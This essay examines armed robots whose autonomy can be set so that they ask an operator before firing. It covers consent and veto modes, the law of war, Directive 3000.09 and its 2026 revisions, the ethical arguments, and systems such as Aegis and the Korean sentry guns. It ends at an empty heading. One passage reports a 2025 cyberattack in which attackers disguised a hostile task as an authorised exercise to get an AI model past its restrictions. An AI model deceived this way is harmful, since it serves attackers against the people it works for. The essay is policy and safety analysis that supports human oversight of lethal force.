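# Armed Robots That Ask Before Firing: Adjustable Autonomy and Human Authorisation of Lethal Force

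## What it means for an armed robot to ask before firing

An armed robot with adjustable autonomy is a weapon that its users can set to do more or less of its work alone, and that in some settings will not use lethal force until a person has agreed. It may be a gun turret, an aircraft, a boat or a tracked vehicle. The autonomy is adjusted in software, so the same gun, with the same radar and ammunition, can either wait for an operator's approval or fire by itself, depending on a setting. "Asking" here means that the software sends a request, which is a message to an operator's screen reporting a possible target, and withholds the command to fire until the operator answers.

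Weapons with such settings are decades old. The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx Close-In Weapon System, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft at short range, since 1980. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), a person normally controls it directly. When there are more incoming threats than one person can track, the operator switches the gun to an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could. Horowitz is a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomy in weapons in 2023.

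### The steps of an engagement and the three modes

An engagement is one use of force against one target, and it has five steps. First, a sensor detects an object. A person or a machine then identifies it as, for example, a drone, a bird or a light aircraft, and if it is a drone, as friendly or hostile. Tracking measures the object's position and speed continuously so that the gun can aim. Selection is the choice to attack this object rather than another or none. Finally, the weapon fires. The steps can overlap, since tracking usually begins before identification is complete and supplies some of the evidence for it.

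Real systems divide the sequence into more steps. In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, Canning lists the functions that Phalanx combines in one automatic system, where a ship would usually have several separate ones: search, detection, threat evaluation, acquisition, track, firing, target destruction, kill assessment and cease fire. He also describes "Auto-Special", a setting of the Aegis air-defence system on US warships, which runs hands-off from first detection through kill assessment to the decision to shoot again. Anyone who writes a rule that a person must approve each engagement must therefore decide whether one approval covers the second shot.

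An autonomy mode determines which of these steps the machine may carry out without a person. In consent mode, the machine may fire only after a person approves that engagement. In veto mode, it fires unless a person stops it in time. In unsupervised mode, it selects and engages targets, and no one can approve or stop individual engagements.

| Step | Consent mode | Veto mode | Unsupervised mode |
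|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine proposes, person confirms | Machine; person may object in time | Machine |
| Track | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Machine proposes, person chooses | Machine; person may object in time | Machine |
| Fire | Machine, only after a yes | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |

In all three modes the machine detects and tracks targets, so the person in consent mode is judging a picture that the machine has assembled. The table also shows that consent and veto mode are similar. The operator may sit at the same screen and look at the same symbols in both, but doing nothing has the opposite effect. An operator who is distracted, wounded, cut off by jamming or still thinking prevents the shot in consent mode and permits it in veto mode.

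Military writers usually speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, and the Army War College's *Robotics and Military Operations* frames the dispute over armed robots in nearly those terms. Horowitz would drop the phrase because he thinks it suggests continuous supervision of each shot, which even ordinary weapons do not have. In his example of an air-to-air missile with a smarter seeker, a commander authorises force, an operator launches the missile, and its software then looks for a target with nobody able to overrule it. This is unsupervised mode on the definitions above, even though two people made decisions before the missile left. The mode still differs from the others because neither the commander nor the operator has seen the particular aircraft that the seeker will pick.

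Horowitz defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A gun in veto mode meets this definition because it can fire without further action by the operator, but a gun in consent mode does not. Switching modes can therefore change whether the same gun counts as an autonomous weapon.

### Where the dial came from

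The idea that automation comes in degrees has a civilian origin. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people should control underwater vehicles, and the mechanical arms on them, from a distance. The popular view at the time was that a system was either automated or it was not. Against this they set a scale of levels, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later presented in a ten-level form:

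- At level 1 the human does everything.
- At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single recommendation.
- At level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
- At level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
- At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in how reliably the human hears about it afterwards.
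- At level 10 it acts without regard to the human at all.

Consent mode corresponds to level 5 and veto mode to level 6. Unsupervised mode takes in everything above.

The scale describes arrangements but doesn't help a designer choose between them, and its originators never meant it to. A single number is also too coarse for a weapon. Parasuraman and colleagues separated four kinds of function (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and let each have its own level. A gun in consent mode would then sit near the top of the scale for detection and tracking and at level 5 for the decision to fire. No scale captures how long a machine can wait for its operator. A mechanical arm taking a nut off a bolt on the seabed can stop halfway and wait as long as it has to, but an armed robot on the battlefield may not be able to.

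John Canning, a chief engineer at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, a US Navy weapons research establishment, applied the idea to armed robots in the 2000s. *A definitive work on factors impacting the arming of unmanned vehicles*, a forum post by Grey Havoc, reproduces the introduction to Canning's 2005 report. According to the introduction, the American public expected few American casualties, which favoured sending machines, but policymakers were reluctant to arm machines because they feared that autonomous ones might end up "going out of control". The armed Predator drone's success in Afghanistan and Yemen had weakened that reluctance somewhat.

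Canning held long discussions with the Navy's legal branch. According to Canning and Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, if a robot's designers meant it to target people, the Navy's lawyers were going to require a person in the loop to tell targets apart and to control the weapon. In his slides, Canning says such a requirement leaves an operator "welded" to each armed machine, which he calls a "performance- and cost-killer" for anyone who wants to use large numbers of them.

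His solution was to let machines attack weapons on their own and to bring in an operator when the target was a person, with a "Dial-a-Level" of autonomy to switch between the two. His slides are a primary source for the image of autonomy as a dial. They are undated, but The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) reported on them that April, so they were made by then. The dial appears in one line of the concept and another in a list of enabling technologies. The slides do not explain who turns it, or what happens if it is turned during an engagement.

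US naval research plans set a goal for 2005 of "dynamic autonomy", under which a vehicle's level of autonomy would depend on the situation, the available bandwidth and whether a person was free to intervene. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) recommended that the Navy make the level of autonomy a required design trade-off in its development contracts.

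### What attracts people to the design

Adjustable autonomy is meant to let a robot act at machine speed when necessary and defer to a human when judgment matters. Both fixed alternatives look worse. If every robot needs its own operator, a force that buys more robots must also hire more people, and Canning and Dabringer note that personnel is typically the largest part of a system's lifetime cost. That is why there is a push to have one operator handle many machines. If the robot never consults anyone, it has to tell an insurgent from a civilian who is dressed the same way. Soldiers already find that hard, and Canning and Dabringer see no reason why it should be easier for a machine.

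A selectable design seems to avoid both drawbacks. The machine handles the routine work and the operator focuses on the few cases that deserve attention, so one operator can cover several machines. Similarly, the preface to *Autonomous Systems*, which Williams and Scharre edited for NATO, credits two contributors, Theunissen and Suarez, with showing that for many tasks a high level of autonomy is not necessarily desirable, and that the best solutions combine machine and human control.

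Asking also requires little bandwidth. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2015), a Washington think tank, estimated that a connection about as fast as a 56K dial-up modem's could let a person authorise targets that emerge during a mission. Limited bandwidth is therefore a weak objection to consent mode, but complete jamming is a much stronger one. Horowitz expects American forces to prepare to fight without reliable communications.

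### The doubt

All of this assumes that when a decision needs a person, there is time for that person to make it. The Register questioned this assumption as soon as it reported Canning's plan. It pointed out that a radar would have trouble telling an attacking manned jet from an incoming missile, and that even with a reliable way to separate them, adding a human reaction and decision period to air defence "may not be a survivable thing to do". In a passage Canning quotes on the Patriot air-defence missile, the radar might lock on to an incoming missile 50 miles away. At five times the speed of sound, the missile covers about a mile every second, which leaves some 50 seconds from lock to impact, and the interceptor needs part of that time.

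Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) made the point more generally in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research. They wrote that requiring soldiers to monitor each robot's actions as they occur may limit the effectiveness for which the robot was built, since one reason to deploy it is that it can act more quickly and on better information than humans can. They went further in listing, among the field's few near-certainties, that a human in the decision loop will "seriously degrade battle efficiency soon". They also expected that robots might soon judge risks in real time better than an operator thousands of miles away. They recommended deploying a robot once extensive trials show that its mistakes are on average no worse than a typical soldier's.

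The first of these claims is hard to dispute, but the second is a forecast. The recommendation compares a robot with a soldier and overlooks that a weapon in consent mode is a robot and a soldier working together, who may do better or worse as a pair than either would alone. The delay is useful if the operator catches the machine's errors, but an operator who approves whatever appears on the screen only slows the weapon down.

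Research on civilian automation gives some reason to worry about the operator's role. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed how automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them, including where the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator of an armed robot that asks before firing has much the same job, watching a screen for hours while little happens and then having seconds to decide whether to authorise killing someone.

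Still, the hardest decisions are not always the ones that must be made fastest. Very little except a missile approaches a ship low over the water at missile speed, so that speed makes the threat easier to identify even as it shortens the time to decide. A single aircraft that has strayed from its route may be much harder to judge, but the operator may have several minutes to do it. The doubt is strongest when an ambiguous object appears late or in a crowd. The crowd is a problem for Phalanx, because its operator switches to automatic mode when there are too many threats for one person to follow, which is also when a friendly aircraft among them would be hardest to pick out.

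### An invented example

An example with invented figures will help keep these questions concrete. A gun defends a base against small drones, with friendly and civilian aircraft flying nearby. It detects a target at 3,000 m and must fire before the target is within 600 m. The target flies straight towards the base at 40 m/s.

The time budget is the number of seconds between the machine's detection of a target and the last moment at which force would still serve its purpose. Here the target has 2,400 m to cover between those two points:

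(3,000 m − 600 m) ÷ 40 m/s = 60 s

The operator has less than the full minute to decide, because the machine must first form a track and propose an identification, the request has to reach the operator, and the answer has to travel back before the gun can fire. The operator also can't identify the object from its speed alone, since a light aircraft coming in to land also flies at about 40 metres per second (144 km/h).

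Suppose the software has labelled the object a drone, but it is a light aircraft and the operator is unsure. In consent mode, an operator who is still hesitating when the object reaches 600 m spares the aircraft. In veto mode, the same hesitation lets the gun fire on it. In unsupervised mode, the software's label determines the outcome, regardless of the operator's doubts. If the object is a drone after all, hesitating in consent mode lets it through to the base.

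The minute also depends on detecting the target early. If a ridge hides the target until it is 1,000 m away, the operator has 400 ÷ 40 = 10 seconds to decide, a sixth of the time. The radar will also have followed the target for less time, so the operator has a shorter track to judge it by.

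## What law and policy demand of the human decision

In the example, the operator has 10 seconds to decide when the ridge hides the target until it is 1,000 m away. Neither the law of war nor the main US policy on autonomous weapons requires an armed force to give the operator this time, because neither requires a person to approve each engagement. But people must still make certain judgments about every attack, so the system must be designed to let someone make them, either at the screen or earlier.

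### The duties behind every attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. It already covers autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, although states have not agreed on a protocol specifically for them. The most relevant duties are distinction, proportionality and precautions, and their fullest treaty text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977).

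Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects. If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires them to presume that the person is one. Even if the label on the screen reads "drone", the light aircraft in the example is a civilian object unless someone is using it for a military purpose.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The law gives no formula for weighing the two. Shooting down a drone over a crowded market calls for a different judgment than shooting it down over an empty field. The gun's radar measures neither the crowd nor the value of what the drone was about to hit.

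Precautions are the practical steps that allow attackers to meet their other duties. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

The Protocol places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can mean a commander, a staff officer or the operator. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. In the Pentagon's view, set out in its *Law of War Manual*, the rules on attacks bind people, not weapons. On that view, a commander who puts a gun in veto mode beside a civilian airfield can break the rule of distinction.

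The law is much less clear about how early a human may make the decision. Suppose the commander of the base knows that no civilian flights are due and no friendly aircraft will be flying between midnight and 5 a.m. On a permissive reading, she can judge in advance that any small, slow object flying at the base during those hours is a hostile drone, and switch the gun to unsupervised mode until 5 a.m. On a stricter reading, nobody can decide to attack an object that nobody has yet seen.

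The duty to cancel an attack complicates the permissive reading. If a medical flight takes off unannounced at 3 a.m., someone has to notice the mistake before the attack can be cancelled, and in unsupervised mode no one is watching. Whether a watching operator is a "feasible" precaution depends on the circumstances, but an armed force that had a free operator and a working radio link would struggle to explain why it used neither.

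### What Directive 3000.09 requires

National policy fills some of this gap. The main American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It binds only that department. As the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out, it does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

Its central requirement is that a weapon's design leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new edition a missed opportunity to clear up the old one's ambiguity. American diplomats have defended the wording in Geneva by arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. They have a point, since a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles and a pilot choosing a bridge to bomb need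 different arrangements. But the phrase alone gives a reviewer little basis for failing a design. Because the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, a commander's decision to switch the gun on could satisfy it.

Under the directive, a gun in consent mode is a "semi-autonomous" weapon, because an operator selects what it attacks, and a gun in veto mode is an "operator-supervised autonomous" weapon. The semi-autonomous category is wider than consent mode, because an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and let the machine choose when to fire. One approval can therefore cover eight drones arriving in formation, but not every drone of a certain model that arrives that night, since a type of target does not count as a group.

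Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The directive does not ban unsupervised mode, and the officials can approve it.

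The review covers any weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. A gun that fires only in consent mode does not need review. If its designers add a veto mode, the gun needs senior approval even if its crew never uses that mode, unless an exemption applies.

The local-defence exemption is the most likely to apply. It covers operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets" to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks on an installation with personnel, or on a vehicle or vessel, crewed or uncrewed. The gun in the example probably qualifies while it guards the base against drones. It would not qualify on a raid, and commanders would need specific approval to use it there. Even at the base there is some doubt, because the directive doesn't define "time-critical" and its drafters may not have meant to include one slow drone that allows 60 seconds. A crewed aircraft is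 presumably materiel too, so the exemption does not by itself rule out killing people. An exempt weapon must still go through testing and legal review and allow for human judgment.

### When the machine must stop or ask

The directive comes closest to imposing a duty to ask in its rule on the limits of an engagement. Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

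Suppose the commander in the example has allowed the gun to engage only within 2,000 m of the base, and a drone it is tracking flies beyond that line. The directive requires the gun to either break off or send a request, and the gun may not continue if nobody answers. For a target inside the limits, the directive does not specify what happens when nobody answers, so it allows a gun in veto mode to fire.

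The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not, if it lost communications, select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition cancelled that text and contains no equivalent rule, so someone who knows only the 2012 edition could wrongly assume that the requirement still applies.

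| Matter | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or degraded link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not pick new targets itself | No specific rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Supervised local defence without senior review | Any target except humans; crewed bases and platforms only | Materiel targets; also covers uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
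| Waiver for urgent military need | Could not remove the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause, but a separate duty of legal review remains |

Some of the protection remains. The 2023 text lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and designers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements from such failures to acceptable levels. A consent-mode gun that chose its own targets when the radio link failed would also have an autonomous mode, which would bring it under senior review. The local-defence exemptions would be hard to invoke, because they assume an operator who can intervene. Senior officials may now approve a behaviour that the old rule prohibited outright, so a buyer who wants the old rule has to write it into the contract.

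### What changed in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it and requires a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No replacement for the 2023 text appears to be public, so that text is still the one to use, but a reviewer should check for a newer edition before citing a paragraph of it. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for updating the definitions because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

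The memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It does not mention approval of individual engagements, and a gun in veto mode could meet its definition.

Military doctrine may be moving the same way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, described unpublished targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April. The guidance describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and includes the possibility that future warfare will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This assurance concerns practice and does not specify which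 decisions are critical.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covered a survey of officials on 10 military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The survey is too limited to establish a general rate, since it covered only 10 of more than 300 projects, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the answers suggest that reviewers should ask for proof of compliance rather than assume it.

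### The international position

In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

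The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects that people cannot adequately predict, and to restrict all others. The restrictions it proposed in 2021 include limiting how long and over what area a weapon operates, keeping it away from places where civilians are present, and requiring human supervisors who can intervene and switch it off in time. Even these proposals do not require a person to approve each engagement. They might allow, within tight limits, a gun in veto mode that fires only at drones, but they would ban the same gun if it targeted infantry.

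The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is weaker and has no legal force. It calls for legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it has no rule about who approves a shot.

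The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines and blinding lasers. On 5 September 2026, its parties agreed in Geneva on elements of a possible instrument. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and others insisted on late changes that removed references to ethics and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Predictability matters because an operator's approval means little if they cannot tell what the weapon will do with it. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* described the document as non-binding and reported that Washington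 had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

A review conference of the convention followed on 16–21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, but the proposal failed. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026, and the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a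 text that nearly all the others want. A weapon that enters development now will probably reach its first reviews before any treaty rule on human approval is in place.

### The moral case for a human decision

The law leaves the matter open, so the case for requiring human authorisation is largely moral. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to initiate lethal force to a machine. In each case, a person must determine that the killing is legitimate. Otherwise, he thinks, the killing is arbitrary even if the target is lawful, because nobody considered whether this human being should die. Asaro also interprets existing law as containing this duty, which is further than most governments will go.

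In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that fighting a just war requires someone whom we can fairly hold responsible for each wrongful death. Suppose a highly autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly, and its commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody should field the weapon if no one can fairly be blamed for such deaths.

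This argument is strongest against machines whose choices their users cannot foresee. A gun that fires on any small object approaching at 40 m/s is crude but predictable. A commander who leaves it switched on near an airfield is an obvious person to blame, just as commanders are already held responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place.

Some opponents of these weapons also criticise the appeal to dignity. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, concluded in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) that such weapons can offend against dignity but that other weapons do too, and that campaigners would be wiser not to rely on dignity alone. A landmine, for example, also kills without anyone considering the victim. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, argues in *Staying in the Loop* (2016) that people should deliberate about a target before any attack. He thinks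 it is inadequate for a person merely to approve a target the machine has picked, because people tend to accept what a computer proposes. By that standard, consent mode may be inadequate.

Ronald Arkin, also a roboticist, replies that the number of wrongful deaths matters most. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about a tenth of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants, for instance by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. A robot feels no fear or anger, and because it has no life to protect, it can hold its fire when in doubt, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot. Arkin expects robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow, well-defined situations, and has supported a moratorium until researchers can show that they do. The survey is evidence that some soldiers mistreat noncombatants,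 but not that robots would treat them better.

Suppose, for illustration, that over 10,000 engagements a gun wrongly kills four people in unsupervised mode and six in consent mode. This could happen if the gun fires unsupervised only when its software is very confident, but in consent mode also submits doubtful targets, some of which operators wrongly approve. Arkin's reasoning favours unsupervised mode. Asaro would reject it because no human had considered whether to kill any of the four. More data would show how often this choice arises, but would not settle their disagreement.

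The disagreement narrows when the gun's targets are drones, because the argument from human dignity doesn't apply to them. Canning's plan to let machines attack weapons but bring in an operator for people relied on much the same distinction. The distinction depends on the machine identifying the target correctly. If it mistakes a light aircraft with people aboard for a drone, the moral case for a human decision applies in full.

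### The moral crumple zone

Asaro's objection also assumes that a person deliberated before each of the six deaths in consent mode. If the operator had 10 seconds and a label on a screen, that is doubtful, yet the record will show that a named person pressed the button.

M. C. Elish, an anthropologist, described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, she argued, the human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots'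 errors, while Elish drew attention to the automation that had left them unprepared and then returned control to them in an emergency.

She interprets a handful of accidents and does not measure how often operators are unfairly blamed. A court might well acquit an operator misled by a faulty display, since war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. An inquiry or the press can still blame the operator, and that blame can ruin a career.

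For an armed robot, the risk is greatest in consent mode, because the operator's approval looks like a decision. On paper, it meets Sparrow's demand for a responsible person, whether or not that person could have decided otherwise. A reviewer can test for this by working out what the operator could have seen to justify refusing, and whether there was time to see it. In the 10-second case, if the screen shows only the software's label and a short track, the operator may have no grounds to refuse even when the target is a light aircraft.

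## Choosing which mode applies, and who may change it

An operator can refuse a shot only if the gun is in a mode that requires approval before firing or allows time for a veto. Someone chose that mode beforehand, perhaps months before, and for some weapons that person may have been a buyer who never met the operator.

### How weapons in service do it

The Aegis combat system, which links the radar and weapons on more than 80 US warships, has the most elaborate arrangement. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes it in *Army of None* (2018) after a visit to the Navy's training centre at Dahlgren. The ship's central computer follows rules that the Navy calls doctrine. Aegis has four settings for engagements, and the person's job differs in each:

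- **Manual:** sailors pick the radar track, work out how to hit it and press the button to fire.
- **Semi-Auto:** the computer does part of the preparation, and a person decides whether to fire.
- **Auto SM:** the computer does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
- **Auto-Special:** the computer fires at any track that meets its parameters unless a person intervenes.

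Auto-Special is veto mode, and the others are forms of consent mode. A captain can use several at once, for example Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may give less warning. The ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors start writing these rules months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew checks whether anything in the area would trigger the rules by mistake. They keep one set of rules for ordinary conditions and another for a saturation attack, in which threats arrive faster than people can assess them.

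Aegis ships also have a physical key, the Fire Inhibit Switch. While its light is red, no voltage can reach the weapons, whatever the software does. Scharre watched a crew in a simulator turn the key to green for each shot and back to red right after, even in Auto-Special. They also destroyed one simulated missile in flight after the computer had launched it. With the key, a person decides whether the ship's weapons can fire, but does not approve each target. While the light is green in Auto-Special, an airliner that fit the parameters would be as exposed as a missile.

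In that demonstration a manual shot took well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special fired within a few seconds of the key turning. The crew faced one target at a time and knew it was coming, so the times measure how fast sailors can work the controls, not how fast they can identify an aircraft in a crowded sky. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the centre, said he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as it was tested and ready. He thought manual control worked against one or two missiles. But a watch of ten or twelve people who are also directing fighters and shooting at patrol boats can miss an incoming threat.

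The Phalanx gun offers a coarser choice between direct control and an automatic mode, in which it engages whatever meets its criteria while the operator supervises. The Ship Self-Defense System, which connects the sensors and weapons on ships without Aegis, offers a similar choice. This system either recommends engagements to operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself, according to a naval training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. It has an automatic mode because less than a minute passes between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it, according to a companion page, *SHIP SELF-DEFENSE SYSTEM (SSDS)*.

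### The Korean sentry guns

Public evidence about South Korea's sentry guns is much poorer. Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 for the demilitarised zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas. Velez-Green (2015) reports in *The South Korean Sentry* that the gun can spot people up to two miles away by day, order them to surrender, recognise raised hands, and fire a machine gun at up to 800 metres.

Samsung, the maker, has consistently claimed that a person authorises each shot. In 2007 it said someone must engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said the robots could not fire automatically. Human Rights Watch (2012) likewise describes the gun in a photo caption as firing if a human gives the command.

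The evidence against this claim is mostly second-hand. The leader of Samsung's design team said in 2007 that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make the decision, but an engineer might say the same of a gun that cannot fire unaided. He also cites Lin and colleagues, Arkin and several news organisations, who all said the gun had an autonomous function. They may have relied on one another, and he describes no test in which the gun fired by itself. He concludes that "we cannot be sure", which seems right. A reviewer should treat human authorisation on the SGR-A1 as the manufacturer's claim rather than an established limit of the software.

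IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes the Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean firm DoDAAM, as a gun that can detect and fire at people on its own out to 3 km, and mentions reported tests in the DMZ. StrategyPage (2020) adds that the gun has numerous safety features against accidental firing, but that most of them can be changed at a customer's request so that software controls the gun from detection to firing. It is unclear whether the gun has ever shot anyone under such control.

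Two armies could buy the same model of the Super aEgis II and receive guns in different modes, and the operator may have no say. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from a US policy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded, and that certification should therefore disclose design choices before a contract is awarded. The Super aEgis II supports this argument, because an inspector has to read the customer's order as well as the operator's manual to know what the gun will do.

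### One switch, or a rule for each type of target

The simplest way to set a mode is one switch for the whole weapon, as on Phalanx. This works only if someone turns the switch at the right moment and one mode suits everything within range. Its great advantage is that everyone can know its position, but loosening control over one target loosens it over all of them. If the crew of the base-defence gun switches to veto mode because six drones are coming from the north, veto mode also applies to a light aircraft approaching from the south.

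A rule for each type of target avoids this. Canning's version lets machines target other machines on their own, but only people may target people. Noel Sharkey has objected that a robot cannot reliably make this distinction, because weapons usually have people holding them or sitting in them, and many harmless objects look like weapons. For example, a robot could mistake a pipe a man is carrying for a rocket launcher. If he is carrying a real launcher, the robot can hardly destroy it without harming him.

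A further problem remains even when the software is usually right. If it mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone, the same error makes the aircraft a target and removes the need for permission from a person who might have noticed the mistake. Suppose the rule is veto mode for drones and consent mode for crewed aircraft, and 500 light aircraft pass within range of the gun in a year. If the software labels 99% of them correctly and mistakes the rest for drones, the gun needs permission to fire at the 495 it has identified correctly, but not at the other five.

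The rule works better where the types are hard to confuse. A sea-skimming missile flying at twice the speed of sound does not resemble an airliner, so using Auto-Special against such missiles is easier to justify. The hypothetical drone flies no faster than a light aircraft coming in to land, so a type rule for this gun would need evidence other than speed, such as a camera image showing the object's size, and would have to treat anything unidentified as crewed.

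### Setting the mode by what is at stake

Burak Oktenli, who studies how to govern autonomous systems, proposed in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a machine's authority to act should depend on the stakes of the action and whether anyone can undo it. A machine might collect more sensor data or change position by itself but would need a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. It would also refer the decision to a person when its inputs were less trustworthy, or when its proposed action did not match its own assessment. For every proposed action, the machine would act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort.

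Oktenli wants these limits enforced by a separate mechanism outside the AI model, preferably anchored in hardware that the model does not control. The Aegis key is a crude version of such a mechanism. He points to a 2025 cyberattack in which attackers passed off a hostile task to an AI model as an authorised exercise. An enemy who can manipulate a model's inputs may be able to get around the model's own restrictions, but this would not unlock a mechanism that the model cannot operate.

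Under the proposal, the machine or the separate mechanism needs information about the stakes. A radar does not detect that the building under a drone's path is a clinic, so someone has to supply that information and keep it current. Oktenli also warns against judging each step in isolation, since a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. For example, if the gun may turn, aim and arm itself without approval, the operator becomes involved only when the engagement is nearly complete.

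Reversibility is a less useful test for a gun than it first appears. Nobody can undo a lethal shot, so a strict reading would put every one in consent mode and leave the machine free only in the steps before firing. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, for example when a drone carrying explosives is heading towards a barracks where 200 people are asleep. The essay devotes much more space to the harm a machine might do by acting than to the harm it might allow by waiting. It is a design argument without test results, and whether software can grade stakes well enough in combat is an open question.

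### Setting the mode by place and time

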